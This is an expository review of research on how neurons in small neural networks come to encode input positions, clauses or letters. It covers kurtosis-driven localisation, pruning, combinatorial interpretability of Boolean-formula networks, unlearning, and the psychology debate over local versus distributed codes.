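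Suppose one position has a correlation of 0.9 with the neuron's weighted sum and another has a correlation of 0.3. With Gaussian inputs, the pushes are 0.72 and 0.24, the same 3 to 1 ratio as the correlations. With inputs of 1 and −1, the pushes are 0.96 and 0.25, a ratio of almost 4 to 1. The more correlated position now gets a disproportionately large push, which raises its correlation further. The weights at neighbouring positions grow too, because the correlations there also depend on nearby weights. The second term in the equation limits the overall size of the weights, so those outside the favoured region shrink.

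For other distributions with variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, the amplifier is approximately √(2/π) · (a − ka³/6) when a is small. If k is negative, the amplifier rises faster than a straight line and favours the largest weights. If k is positive, it rises more slowly and limits them. Lufkin and colleagues therefore claim that a neuron will localise if k is sufficiently negative and will not if k is sufficiently positive, but they do not derive an exact threshold. When k is close to zero, the amplifier can lie below the straight line for small correlations and above it for large ones, so the sign of k no longer determines whether the neuron localises.

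### Tests of the kurtosis condition

To test the claim, Lufkin and colleagues trained the single neuron on inputs with a range of excess kurtoses, using 30 sets of random starting weights. Some inputs came from Ingrosso and Goldt's procedure, which can only produce excess kurtoses between −2 and 0, and the rest came from a procedure that can also produce positive ones. The inverse participation ratio came close to its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and was almost zero when it was positive. The results hardly varied across the 30 sets of starting weights, and the two kinds of input gave similar curves.

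The starting weights affect where a neuron localises. The data are statistically alike at all positions, so they don't favour any region. For inputs of 1 and −1, Lufkin and colleagues compared the peak of the trained weights with the peak their equation predicts from the same starting weights. The two were at exactly the same position in 26 of 28 cases and far apart in the other two. This is a good result for an equation that strictly applies only early in training. Once a few weights dominate, the neuron's weighted sum is no longer made up of many small contributions, and the predicted peaks were less sharp than the real ones.

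The region a neuron covers may also change during training. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained a single neuron on batches of ten inputs, its receptive field drifted along the input and sometimes jumped to a different place, while its bias and output weight stayed roughly constant. A list of which neuron covers which region may therefore be out of date after further training.

Non-Gaussian data do not always lead to localisation. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the covariances, a single neuron trained on shift-invariant data from an elliptical distribution learns weights that form a sine wave. In an elliptical distribution, the contours of equal probability density are ellipses, as they are for a Gaussian, but the tails can be much heavier. In one of their tests, the tails were so heavy that the neuron's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, but the weights were still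 within about 10% of a sine wave. In two other tests with elliptical data, the weights were within about 4% of a sine wave or, in one case, a constant, which counts as a wave of zero frequency.

The single-neuron theory also predicted the behaviour of networks with 10 hidden neurons and 40 input positions, at least when the output weights were fixed. The neurons localised sharply when the excess kurtosis was −0.93, but their weights formed slow waves when it was 3.28.

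Neurons localise less clearly when the output weights are also trained, as they usually are. In one such network of Lufkin and colleagues, trained on inputs with an excess kurtosis of −1.17, three of the four receptive fields they show were localised, though less sharply than for a single neuron, and the fourth was a slow wave. Ingrosso and Goldt saw neurons localise early in training and later acquire an oscillating component, but the oscillation did not appear when they fixed the output weights.

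The kurtosis condition is also specific to this kind of learning. Independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the inputs whose distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible, in either direction. Lufkin and colleagues found that it produced localised receptive fields on inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where their theory predicts that a trained neuron would not localise. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) nevertheless uses independent component analysis as a simplified model of what deep networks learn. On patches of natural images, the algorithm finds filters similar to those in the first layer of deep convolutional networks. Those networks have local connections by design, as do those that *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) studies, so work on them does not show how a fully connected network could become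 local.

### Removing weights

All the fully connected networks described so far learned from synthetic data. Ingrosso and Goldt note that such networks do not develop a convolutional structure on ordinary image classification without additional techniques. One such technique is iterative magnitude pruning, in which a researcher trains the network, deletes the weights closest to zero, resets the remaining weights to values from early in training, and trains again. Pellegrini and Biroli found in 2022 that repeating this several times leaves many hidden neurons connected only to a small region of the image.

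Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields in Fully Connected Neural Networks*, tried to explain the finding. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Their network had 3,072 inputs, one for each pixel in each of three colours, and two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Each round of pruning removed 30% of the remaining weights, so 2.8% were left after ten rounds. To measure how local a neuron was, they counted how often each distance and direction occurred between pairs of pixels still connected to it, then fitted a bell-shaped surface to the counts. A narrower surface means a more local neuron.

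Again, the result depended on non-Gaussian statistics. Redman and colleagues made a Gaussian copy of the dataset with the same means and covariances, estimated separately for each class and colour. When they pruned a network trained on this copy, the remaining connections had no obvious structure, and the fitted surfaces were much wider.

They also compared different ways of pruning the network trained on the photographs. Removing the same number of weights at random did not produce localised neurons, so having few connections isn't enough. Removing all the smallest weights in a single round produced some localisation, but noisier and weaker than after ten rounds. This suggests that the largest weights were already somewhat clustered after ordinary training, and that repeated pruning and retraining sharpened the clusters.

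Redman and colleagues think that pruning works through a feedback loop, in which more localised neurons have less Gaussian weighted sums, and less Gaussian sums lead to further localisation. The kurtosis of the weighted sums rose almost steadily over the rounds, and by more than with a single round of pruning. They also calculated how deleting a single weight would change the kurtosis. On average, deleting a weight that pruning was about to remove would make the sums less Gaussian, while deleting one that survived until later rounds would make them more Gaussian. For example, deleting a weight that disappeared in round 8 would have made the sums more Gaussian at any stage before the end of round 7, and less Gaussian after that.

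This result is striking because the pruning procedure selects weights only by their size, without using kurtosis. It does not prove that the loop causes localisation, since the scores are averages over large groups of weights and are calculated for deleting only one weight at a time. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible to show that pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible, because this would require comparing all possible choices of weights.

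Redman and colleagues point out that their results seem to conflict with those of Lufkin and colleagues, who need negative excess kurtosis for localisation, while the pruned networks localised with a kurtosis above 3. They suggest that the difference may come from how stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, behaves on large sets of real images. But Lufkin and colleagues' condition applies to the values at each input position, whereas Redman and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the neurons' weighted sums. The example of elliptical data with infinite kurtosis shows that the kurtosis of the sums is a poor guide to localisation. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, the excess kurtosis of the sums even fell below zero as the neurons localised. A fairer comparison would start with the kurtosis of the pixel values in the photographs. It would also have to separate the effect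 of training from that of pruning, because Lufkin and colleagues' networks kept all their weights.

### Regions and single positions

A neuron tuned to a region does not meet the standard for one-to-one alignment, because regions overlap. Suppose a neuron in a network with 100 input positions has a weight of 1 from position 50, 0.5 from positions 49 and 51, 0.25 from positions 48 and 52, and 0 from all the others. Its inverse participation ratio is 0.43, far above the 0.03 that random weights would give on average. If one such neuron is centred on each position, every neuron has a high ratio and its own peak. But each neuron still responds to five positions, and each position drives five neurons. A researcher who compared only the peaks would wrongly conclude that the network was aligned.

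Setting the neuron centred on position 50 to zero would not erase the hidden layer's information about that position, because four other neurons still respond to it. It would also weaken the layer's response to positions 48, 49, 51 and 52. The representation still counts as localised because the group of neurons that responds to each position is small and easy to identify.

Several neurons can also share almost the same region. Ingrosso and Goldt's one-dimensional network has 301 hidden neurons for 100 positions. If about half of the neurons localised, as in the image network, there would be about 150 localised neurons for those 100 positions.

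The single neurons studied by Lufkin and colleagues, with inverse participation ratios near 1, come closer to standing for one position. But each network has only one neuron, so the question of how neurons and positions pair up does not arise. Nearby input positions also carry overlapping information. In the class with longer correlations in Ingrosso and Goldt's one-dimensional task, the underlying random numbers have a correlation of 0.95 at neighbouring positions and 0.64 at positions three steps apart. Even a neuron connected only to position 50 would therefore carry a good deal of information about positions 49 and 51 on ordinary inputs.

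Their task also does not require the network to keep positions separate. The two classes differ in how far correlations extend, and within each class that distance is the same everywhere in the input. With equal output weights, the network averages its hidden neurons' activations, so a strong response near position 50 has the same effect on the output as an equally strong response near position 90.

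## Networks that compute logical formulas with each input spread over several neurons

In a logical formula, each input position has its own role. In the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), each position holds a variable that is 1 for true or 0 for false. The formula is true when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or when x₃ and x₄ are both 1. Each AND group is a clause, and a formula that joins clauses with OR is in disjunctive normal form. Unlike the image classifiers with localised receptive fields, a network that computes this formula can't treat all positions alike, because x₁ and x₂ together make it true while x₁ and x₃ together do not.

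A network with a single hidden layer cannot compute this formula unless some hidden neurons combine variables. If each hidden neuron depended on only one variable, the output neuron would add up a separate contribution from each variable and compare the total with a threshold. The formula is true when only x₁ and x₂ are on or only x₃ and x₄ are on, and false when only x₁ and x₃ are on or only x₂ and x₄ are on. Each variable is on in exactly one of the two true inputs and exactly one of the two false inputs, so the totals for the true inputs add up to the same number as the totals for the false inputs. This is impossible if both true totals exceed the threshold and neither false total does.

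### Feature channels

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small ReLU networks on such formulas with gradient descent and examined how the neurons combine the variables. They describe the networks in terms of feature channels. A feature is something the network computes, such as a clause, and its channel is a set of neurons that encodes it and that its inputs share. All the variables in a clause have positive weights into the same neurons, which make up the clause's code, and each of these neurons computes the clause separately. For two variables, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does this exactly, since it is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise.

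The three made-up neurons below compute the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). The output neuron adds their activations and outputs "true" if the total is above 1.5.

| Neuron | Weight from x₁ | from x₂ | from x₃ | from x₄ | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first clause has the code {P, Q} and the second has {Q, R}. These are the activations for all sixteen possible inputs:

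| Variables that are on | P, Q, R | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | False |
| One from each clause | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | False |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | True |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | True |
| x₁, x₂ and one other | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | True |
| x₃, x₄ and one other | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | True |
| All four | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | True |

Variables x₁ and x₂ are each spread over neurons P and Q, and x₃ and x₄ are each spread over Q and R, so no neuron belongs to a single variable. A mapping from positions to neurons can therefore be exact and easy to read without being one-to-one.

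Q serves both clauses, so it also responds when one variable from each is on. This false signal is harmless because it activates only one neuron, while a true clause activates two. Clauses can share neurons as long as a true clause activates clearly more neurons than a false combination.

Several of the usual tests would make this network look disordered. A single impulse of 1 activates none of the three neurons, because one variable can't overcome the bias. The inverse participation ratios of the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, no higher than the average of 0.5 for random weights from four positions. The two-impulse test does reveal the code, since switching on x₁ and x₂ together produces an interaction of +1 in P and Q, while switching on x₁ and x₃ produces the same interaction only in Q.

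Ablation gives mixed results. Setting P to zero causes only one error, on the input where only x₁ and x₂ are on. Setting Q to zero causes errors on six of the seven inputs that make the formula true, because only the input with all four variables on still reaches the threshold.

The channel also does not store its variables. The three activations are the same when only x₁ is on as when nothing is on, so the rest of the network cannot recover x₁ from them. The code for x₁ shows where the network combines x₁ with its partner. A network that had to copy x₁ to its output would need a different hidden layer.

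### A trained network with sixteen inputs

Training produces similar but less tidy codes. The same three researchers, two of whom work at the software company Red Hat, describe an example in the company's article *How neural networks might actually think* (2025). The network had 16 input positions, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron. Its formula joined eight clauses of two variables each, and every variable appeared in exactly one clause. The training data were 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables on.

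The researchers then separated the hidden neurons by the sign of their output weights. A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the answer towards "true". Among these neurons, the weights from the two variables of a clause were almost identical, and the biases were all clearly negative, as an AND requires. The article lists the codes of three clauses, numbering both variables and neurons from 0:

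| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Neuron 6 appears in all three codes, so it serves at least six variables. Neuron 4 responds to four clauses, and its activation is similar whether x₃ is on with its partner x₁₁ or with x₄, which belongs to another clause. The rest of the code separates these two cases, because x₃ and x₁₁ together activate six neurons, while x₃ and x₄ activate only neurons 0 and 4.

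Other combinations leave a smaller margin. The codes for x₃ and x₅ share neurons 6, 10 and 15, so if the positive weights are all of similar size, this false pair activates three neurons. The true pair x₉ and x₁₃ activates only four.

Neurons with negative output weights help widen the gap. Neuron 3 has positive weights from x₃ and x₄, so when both are on, it pushes the answer strongly towards "false". Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so when this true pair is on, the two contributions largely cancel and the push is much weaker. The Red Hat article reports that the weights from partners tend to have opposite signs in negative neurons and the same sign in positive ones.

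A fourth neuron, S, can do the same job in the small example. It has the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, no bias and an output weight of −1. When x₁ and x₃ are on, S has an activation of 2 and lowers the total from 1 to −1. When x₁ and x₂ are on, its activation is 0 and the total stays at 2. S leaves the total unchanged for the other three false pairs, which would need further negative neurons, but it doesn't make any right answer wrong.

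### Reading the formula from the weights

Adler and colleagues read these codes without running the network on any input. In the small example, they take the neurons with positive output weights and replace each input weight by its sign. For every variable, they then list the neurons in which its weight is positive. The lists are {P, Q} for x₁ and x₂ and {Q, R} for x₃ and x₄. Variables with the same list belong to the same clause, so one clause contains x₁ and x₂ and the other contains x₃ and x₄. The negative biases suggest that each clause is an AND, and the positive output weights suggest that the network joins the clauses with OR.

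The published heat maps of the 16-input network make the pattern look easier to find than it is, because the researchers sorted the variables by the known formula. Before sorting, a reader could see little in the weights except that neuron 2 hardly took part. Someone who did not know the formula would have to compare all 120 pairs of variables, but that takes very little work. Adler and colleagues report that they could extract the complete codes and computations from the weights for formulas without negated variables and for a one-dimensional version of a vision task.

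Signs alone don't determine which formula a ReLU network computes, although they are a natural thing to read because reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive numbers never changes a sign. Suppose the biases of P, Q and R were −0.5 and the output threshold were 0.25. Any single true variable would then make the output true, so the network would compute x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ OR x₄ with the same signs as before. To distinguish AND from OR, a researcher has to compare the size of the bias with the size of the weights. Adler and colleagues do take some account of sizes, since they describe the networks as computing a soft AND, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b), in which training adjusts b to the weights.

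Adler and colleagues found such codes for several other kinds of formula, including ones with negated variables. The most surprising was conjunctive normal form, which joins OR groups with AND, as in (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄). This formula is false exactly when both variables in some group are off. A network can therefore check whether any group is completely off, which is again an OR of ANDs, and reverse the answer. They found that training produced a code of this kind.

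Reading a network's weights can also reveal what a test of behaviour misses. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on formulas and then tried to make them forget one clause. One method was gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on that clause. They tuned it on a standard case until the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others. The weights that encoded the forgotten clause had barely changed direction. In 46% of runs, retraining the network on only the other clauses restored recognition of at least 80% of the forgotten clause's examples. The researchers also trained a new network to imitate the old one without the unwanted clause. The original code was absent from the new network, and retraining on the other clauses never restored recognition within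 60 passes through the data.

### How many codes fit

Neither of the networks described so far has to share neurons between clauses. In the small example, P and R could compute the formula without Q if the output threshold were 0.5. In the 16-input network, eight neurons could each compute one clause, leaving eight unused. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, calls such sharing incidental polysemanticity, meaning that a network overlaps its features even though it has enough neurons to separate them. The survey treats a shortage of neurons as the main reason for sharing, but the 16-input network shows that sharing can occur without one.

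The random starting weights may influence which neurons a code uses, so a different starting point may give x₃ a different set of neurons. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied sparse subnetworks that match the full network when retrained alone from their original weights. These subnetworks corresponded to places where the starting weights were already close to the final codes.

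When there are many clauses, their codes have to share a limited number of neurons. The Red Hat article describes networks trained on 64 clauses of four variables each, with 32 input positions, so a variable appears in eight clauses on average. Each variable needs positive weights into the code of every clause it belongs to. The researchers varied the hidden layer from 4 to 128 neurons and counted, for each clause, the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of the clause's variables. As the hidden layer grew, the average count per clause rose and the error fell.

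This pattern was about twice as common as in a random comparison for the smallest networks, and almost 1.7 times as common for networks with 128 neurons. The most common pattern in negative neurons was three negative weights and one positive, but with 128 neurons it was only 1.16 times as common as in the random comparison. The evidence for a code is therefore considerably stronger in the positive neurons.

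Adler and colleagues conclude that a network makes more errors when no more codes fit into its weight matrix, and that it seems to have no other method to use. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because a wider hidden layer also has more weights.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of crowding while holding the number of non-zero weights constant. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons on eight clauses of four variables each. One neuron per clause would have been enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) is positive only when all four variables are on. Training did not find this solution. The network developed clear codes for four of the eight clauses and reached 78.7% accuracy.

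They then split each neuron into two, divided its input weights between the halves and continued training. Accuracy reached 99.4% when they kept the variables of each clause together and 88.7% when they divided the weights at random. The first split worked partly because it gave the network information about the clauses, but the random split gave no such information and still helped.

Splitting destroys many copies of each code but far more of the overlaps. If each weight goes to one of the two halves at random, the four variables of a clause stay together with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. Two clauses still share a half only if all eight of their variables land in it, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. Kong and colleagues also tested networks with the same number of neurons and non-zero weights but without dividing the inputs into separate groups. These generally did worse, which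 suggests that the improvement came from less overlap and not simply from more neurons.

### Limits outside small formulas

Most of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and inputs whose meaning is known in advance. Having only one hidden layer matters because using the procedure requires knowing what each column of the weight matrix represents. Each column corresponds to an input position in the first layer, but in later layers it corresponds to a neuron that may already represent several features, so matching the signs of two columns no longer shows which features belong together.

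Adler and colleagues propose factoring each later weight matrix into two parts. One would separate the mixed features arriving from the previous layer, and the other would assign them to new codes, whose signs a researcher could then read. They tried this on networks with one extra layer before the hidden layer, and describe the work as preliminary and somewhat limited.

Adler and colleagues defend the use of logical formulas on the grounds that a researcher can control the number of features and how they interact, and can generate as much data as needed. This is a good reason to begin with formulas, but it does not show that networks trained on other data use the same codes. They speculate that soft logic is central to many more complex computations. The version of the paper listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the more modest title *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

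The code is harder to find when nobody knows the features, as results on images show. Kong and colleagues applied their splitting method to image classifiers and grouped the inputs by similarities in the trained weights, since there were no clauses to group them by. Accuracy improved, but only about as much as with random groups. They conclude that their grouping probably did not recover the true features of the data. They leave transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work.

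In language models, the strong activations of a neuron that responds to several concepts often fall into distinct clusters, one for each concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that a small set of other neurons active at the same time could identify each cluster. If so, common features would correspond to small groups of neurons, much as clauses do in the Boolean networks. According to the paper, features spread thinly over many neurons would be much harder to interpret.

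## Memory networks in psychology and the dispute over single-neuron codes

Psychologists argued about single hidden neurons long before anyone tried to read logical clauses from a weight matrix. In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted local and distributed representations. Their approach to modelling the mind, parallel distributed processing (PDP), became closely associated with distributed codes. Critics of PDP, including Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol, objected that modellers usually assumed distributed codes without examining individual neurons. Much of the dispute was later about networks that hold a list in memory.

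### Recalling a list in order

In immediate serial recall, a standard test of short-term memory, people repeat a list of letters in the order they received them. Botvinick and Plaut built a recurrent network for this task in *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006). It had 27 input slots, 200 hidden neurons and 27 output neurons. Each letter of the alphabet had its own input slot and output neuron. The remaining input slot signaled the start of recall, and the remaining output neuron marked the end of the list.

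Botvinick and Plaut's network read one letter per time step and, after a signal, had to output the letters in the same order. The training lists grew by one letter at a time, from one letter up to a maximum, and then started again from one. Most models of the time stored order by temporarily linking a representation of each item to a separate representation of its position. This network had no such links and had to hold the whole list in its hidden activations.

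It did this with a conjunctive code, in which the pattern for a letter depends on its place in the list, so K has different patterns in first and third place. Adding up one fixed pattern per letter would not work, because K followed by A would give the same total as A followed by K. A separate neuron for each combination of letter and place would require 234 neurons for 26 letters and nine places, more than the network had. Botvinick and Plaut concluded that the network relied on distributed patterns.

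The table illustrates what a neuron in such a network might be selective for. It lists the activations of three made-up neurons while the network reads a letter.

| Letter and place | K neuron | Third-place neuron | K-in-third-place neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| K in first place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K in third place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A in first place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in third place | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who compared only K in third place with A in first place would see the same difference in all three neurons. To tell them apart, the researcher has to present every letter in every place and calculate how much of each neuron's variance depends on the letter alone, on the place alone, and on the combination. With 26 letters and nine places, the letter explains all the variance of the K neuron, and the place explains all the variance of the third-place neuron. For the K-in-third-place neuron,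 the letter alone explains about 11%, the place alone about 3%, and the combination the remaining 86%.

None of the three neurons stores the content of third place, which would require a different activation for each letter that could appear there.

In *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* (2009), Bowers, Damian and Davis criticised the network. They contrasted its code with the more common view that the same unit represents the letter A at the start and at the end of a list, while a separate representation encodes order. They also argued that brain studies reporting neurons that respond to an item in a particular position had often also found neurons that respond to items regardless of order, and to order regardless of items. Botvinick and Plaut responded to this argument in *Postscript* the same year.

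### The superposition catastrophe

Holding several items at once is a problem for a network even when their order doesn't matter. Suppose four hidden neurons represent "cat" as (1, 1, 0, 0), "dog" as (0, 0, 1, 1), "pen" as (1, 0, 1, 0) and "cup" as (0, 1, 0, 1). Each pattern is easy to recognise alone, but "cat" and "dog" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do "pen" and "cup", so the total doesn't show which pair the network is holding. Von der Malsburg described this ambiguity in 1986, and psychologists call it the superposition catastrophe.

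The problem disappears with one neuron per word, because the first pair gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second gives (0, 0, 1, 1). A University of Bristol press release similarly says that activating the units for Monica and Joey together causes no confusion if each has their own unit.

Botvinick and Plaut accepted that overlapping patterns can be ambiguous, but argued that their network handled this ambiguity by learning a bias towards the sequences most likely given its training. Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis proposed a different solution in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They trained a new recurrent network to hold several words at once, without regard to order, and found hidden neurons that responded selectively to single letters or words. Such neurons became more common as the demand for superposition increased. The researchers suggested that the cortex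 may contain selective neurons for the same reason.

Distributed patterns can, however, remain unambiguous when added. The rotated copying network with four hidden neurons represents each position as a pattern over all four, and these patterns are at right angles to each other. The patterns for positions 1 and 2 add up to (1, 0, 1, 0), and no other set of positions gives that total. The "cat" and "dog" example is ambiguous because any three of its four patterns determine the fourth. The pressure towards selective neurons should therefore depend on how many combinations a network has to distinguish and how similar their patterns are.

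### When list networks develop letter neurons

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested this by varying vocabulary size. Their network also had 200 hidden neurons, but it recalled lists of words. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. Each of these 30 sounds had its own input slot, and the researchers called them all letters, although some of the vowels were pairs such as "ea".

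One network learned 30 of the words and another learned 300, in lists of up to nine. Training stopped when they recalled six familiar words with 50% accuracy, about as well as people do. This took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same vocabularies one word at a time.

They then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and recorded the activation of every hidden neuron. A neuron's selectivity for a letter was the smallest gap between its activations for words with the letter and words without it. For example, if every word with a K produced an activation of at least 0.8 and no other word produced more than 0.1, the neuron's selectivity for K would be 0.7.

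| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of novel words | Neurons scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Close to familiar words | 14 |

Each of the 14 neurons stood for a different letter. With a threshold of 0.1, the network had 33 selective neurons covering 23 of the 30 letters, although four of these neurons were less active for their letter than for all the others. Five repetitions of the experiment produced selective neurons only in the same condition, with an average of 12.4 at the higher threshold and 23.8 at the lower one.

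Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity of the added patterns. With 30 words, the network can use a bias towards familiar words to work out which words a total contains, but the bias also turns novel words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same total, so the network has to separate the letters. It then no longer needs the bias and can recall novel words.

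The network with letter neurons had also trained the longest, so the researchers tested whether a hard task alone could produce such neurons. They trained networks on single words with fewer and fewer hidden neurons, down to ten. The smallest network needed 10 million trials to learn the vocabulary, but no neuron in any of these networks reached 0.5.

They also examined networks from earlier studies. The 2006 network, trained on a small vocabulary of letters, had no neuron at the 0.5 level. A later network by Botvinick and Plaut, with 75 hidden neurons and 999 of 1,000 possible syllables in its training vocabulary, had 18 such neurons. This is good evidence that the training task influences whether letter neurons develop. It doesn't show that networks need letter neurons to recall novel words, since the networks trained on single words recalled novel words without any.

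To find out whether the network used its letter neurons, Bowers and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing one of the 29 neurons that were more active for their letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between neurons. Removing one neuron for the letter I caused failure on every word with an I, although its selectivity was only 0.42, while removing another neuron for the same letter, with a selectivity of 0.99, had no effect.

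Removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. When any of the 14 neurons with scores of at least 0.5 was removed, the network failed on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the other 15. Duplicates may explain some of this difference, but the only neuron for X had a selectivity of 0.86, and removing it had no effect. Bowers and colleagues think the network probably also had a distributed code for X.

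These results concern letters and do not test whether neurons stand for places in a list. The researchers presented words one at a time, both when they recorded neurons and when they removed them, so every word was the first and only item. A neuron that responded to K in any word of a list would have looked the same as one that responded to K only in the first word. K's place within the word did not vary either, because K appeared only as an opening consonant. K has its own slot in the input vector, so a neuron for K is aligned with that slot, but the experiment does not show whether it is aligned with a time step.

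### Local codes in feed-forward networks

Selective neurons can also develop in networks that process only one input at a time. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, counted them in networks with a single hidden layer. Each input had 500 slots holding 0 or 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 slots, all set to 1 for its members. The other 450 slots were random, and in the standard version a third of them held a 1. The training set had 50 examples of each class. The network had to output a pattern of 50 numbers, half of them 1, that identified the class.

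Gale and colleagues called a neuron a local code if its activations for one class were separated from those for the other nine classes by a gap of more than 0.05. All the networks classified every input correctly, and usually between 0 and 10% of their hidden neurons were local codes. The percentage was highest in networks with about 500 hidden neurons, and the number was highest in those with about 1,000. Larger networks had fewer local codes, which the researchers attribute to spare capacity that makes such codes unnecessary.

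Local codes were also more common with fewer training examples and when the random part of the input contained fewer 1s, which made the class's block stand out. The researchers weakened the blocks by changing some of their 1s to 0s at random. According to the curve they fitted for 500 hidden neurons, changing a tenth of each block reduced the number of local codes from about 21 to 11. Local codes disappeared at around 40%, even though the blocks still contained nearly twice the proportion of 1s found elsewhere.

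The researchers had chosen distributed output patterns because they worried that one output neuron per class would encourage local codes in the hidden layer. When they did use one output neuron per class, it had the opposite effect, and the hidden layer had very few local codes. They suggest that a network needs only a small number of local codes and adds few in the hidden layer if the output already provides them. But the networks of Bowers and colleagues had one output neuron per letter and still developed letter neurons, so this explanation can't apply to every task.

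Gale and colleagues also varied dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the hidden neurons at each step:

| Dropout | Networks trained | Average number of local codes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

They argue that local codes protect against this kind of noise. If dropout switches off 20% of the neurons, a code spread over the whole layer loses some information every time, while a single neuron stays intact 80% of the time, and duplicates make a total loss less likely. An average of 74 local codes for ten classes does imply many duplicates. But the effect is large only at dropout rates of 70% and 90%. Between 20% and 50%, which Gale and colleagues describe as the usual range, the averages are close to the one without dropout.

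Because these networks never hold two items at once, the superposition catastrophe can't be the only cause of selective neurons. The two studies also used very different thresholds. Gale and colleagues' two example neurons have gaps of 0.12 and 0.2, so neither would have counted as selective at the 0.5 threshold that Bowers and colleagues used.

A neuron can also be selective for a class without being selective for an input position. The simplest way to detect a class here is to add up the 50 slots in its block. A neuron with equal weights from those slots and none from the others would have an inverse participation ratio of only 0.02. It would be localised on a region of the input, like the neurons in Ingrosso and Goldt's image classifier, and could detect the class perfectly without standing for any single slot.

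### Whether a neuron can represent one thing

In 2009, Bowers reviewed highly selective neurons in the brain and argued that they were compatible with local codes. Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that no one can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. This is the best-known objection to counting selective neurons, and it predates these experiments.

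Plaut and McClelland discuss a study of 850 neurons in the temporal lobe, in which one neuron responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The neuron may have detected a feature that only one face in the set had but that many other faces share. A supporter of local codes could say that the remaining neurons stand for faces outside the set, but then the apparently selective neuron might respond to faces outside the set too. Plaut and McClelland also cite an estimate that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, may respond to 50 to 150 objects.

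Tests on small artificial networks partly answer this objection. Bowers and colleagues tested all 1,000 words that their input format allowed, but only as single words. Gale and colleagues say they chose a simple task so that they could test all the patterns, but the random part of their inputs allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ different members of each class, of which a standard training set contained 50. They accept that researchers have to decide which data a network can reasonably be expected to tell apart, and that selectivity is relative to this choice.

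Plaut and McClelland also point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of entities. Their example is McClelland and Rumelhart's hand-built 1981 model of reading, which has a unit for each letter at each of four positions in a word. The unit for T in first position is a local code for that letter in that position, but it is part of a distributed code for words, because "time" activates four such units and many other words share each of them. For everyday objects, it is hard to say what the entities are. Plaut and McClelland ask whether someone who eats toast every morning has a neuron for each slice, for each kind of toast or for toast in general. This difficulty does not arise for input positions, because the network's input format fixes the list of entities.

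Plaut and McClelland also deny that PDP requires every neuron to respond to many unrelated things. They think the modeller should let training determine the representation, which will differ between tasks. Bowers and colleagues rely on the same principle when they argue that letter neurons must be useful because nobody built them in. A trained network with letter neurons is therefore evidence against the assumption that PDP models always learn distributed codes, but not against PDP as Plaut and McClelland define it.

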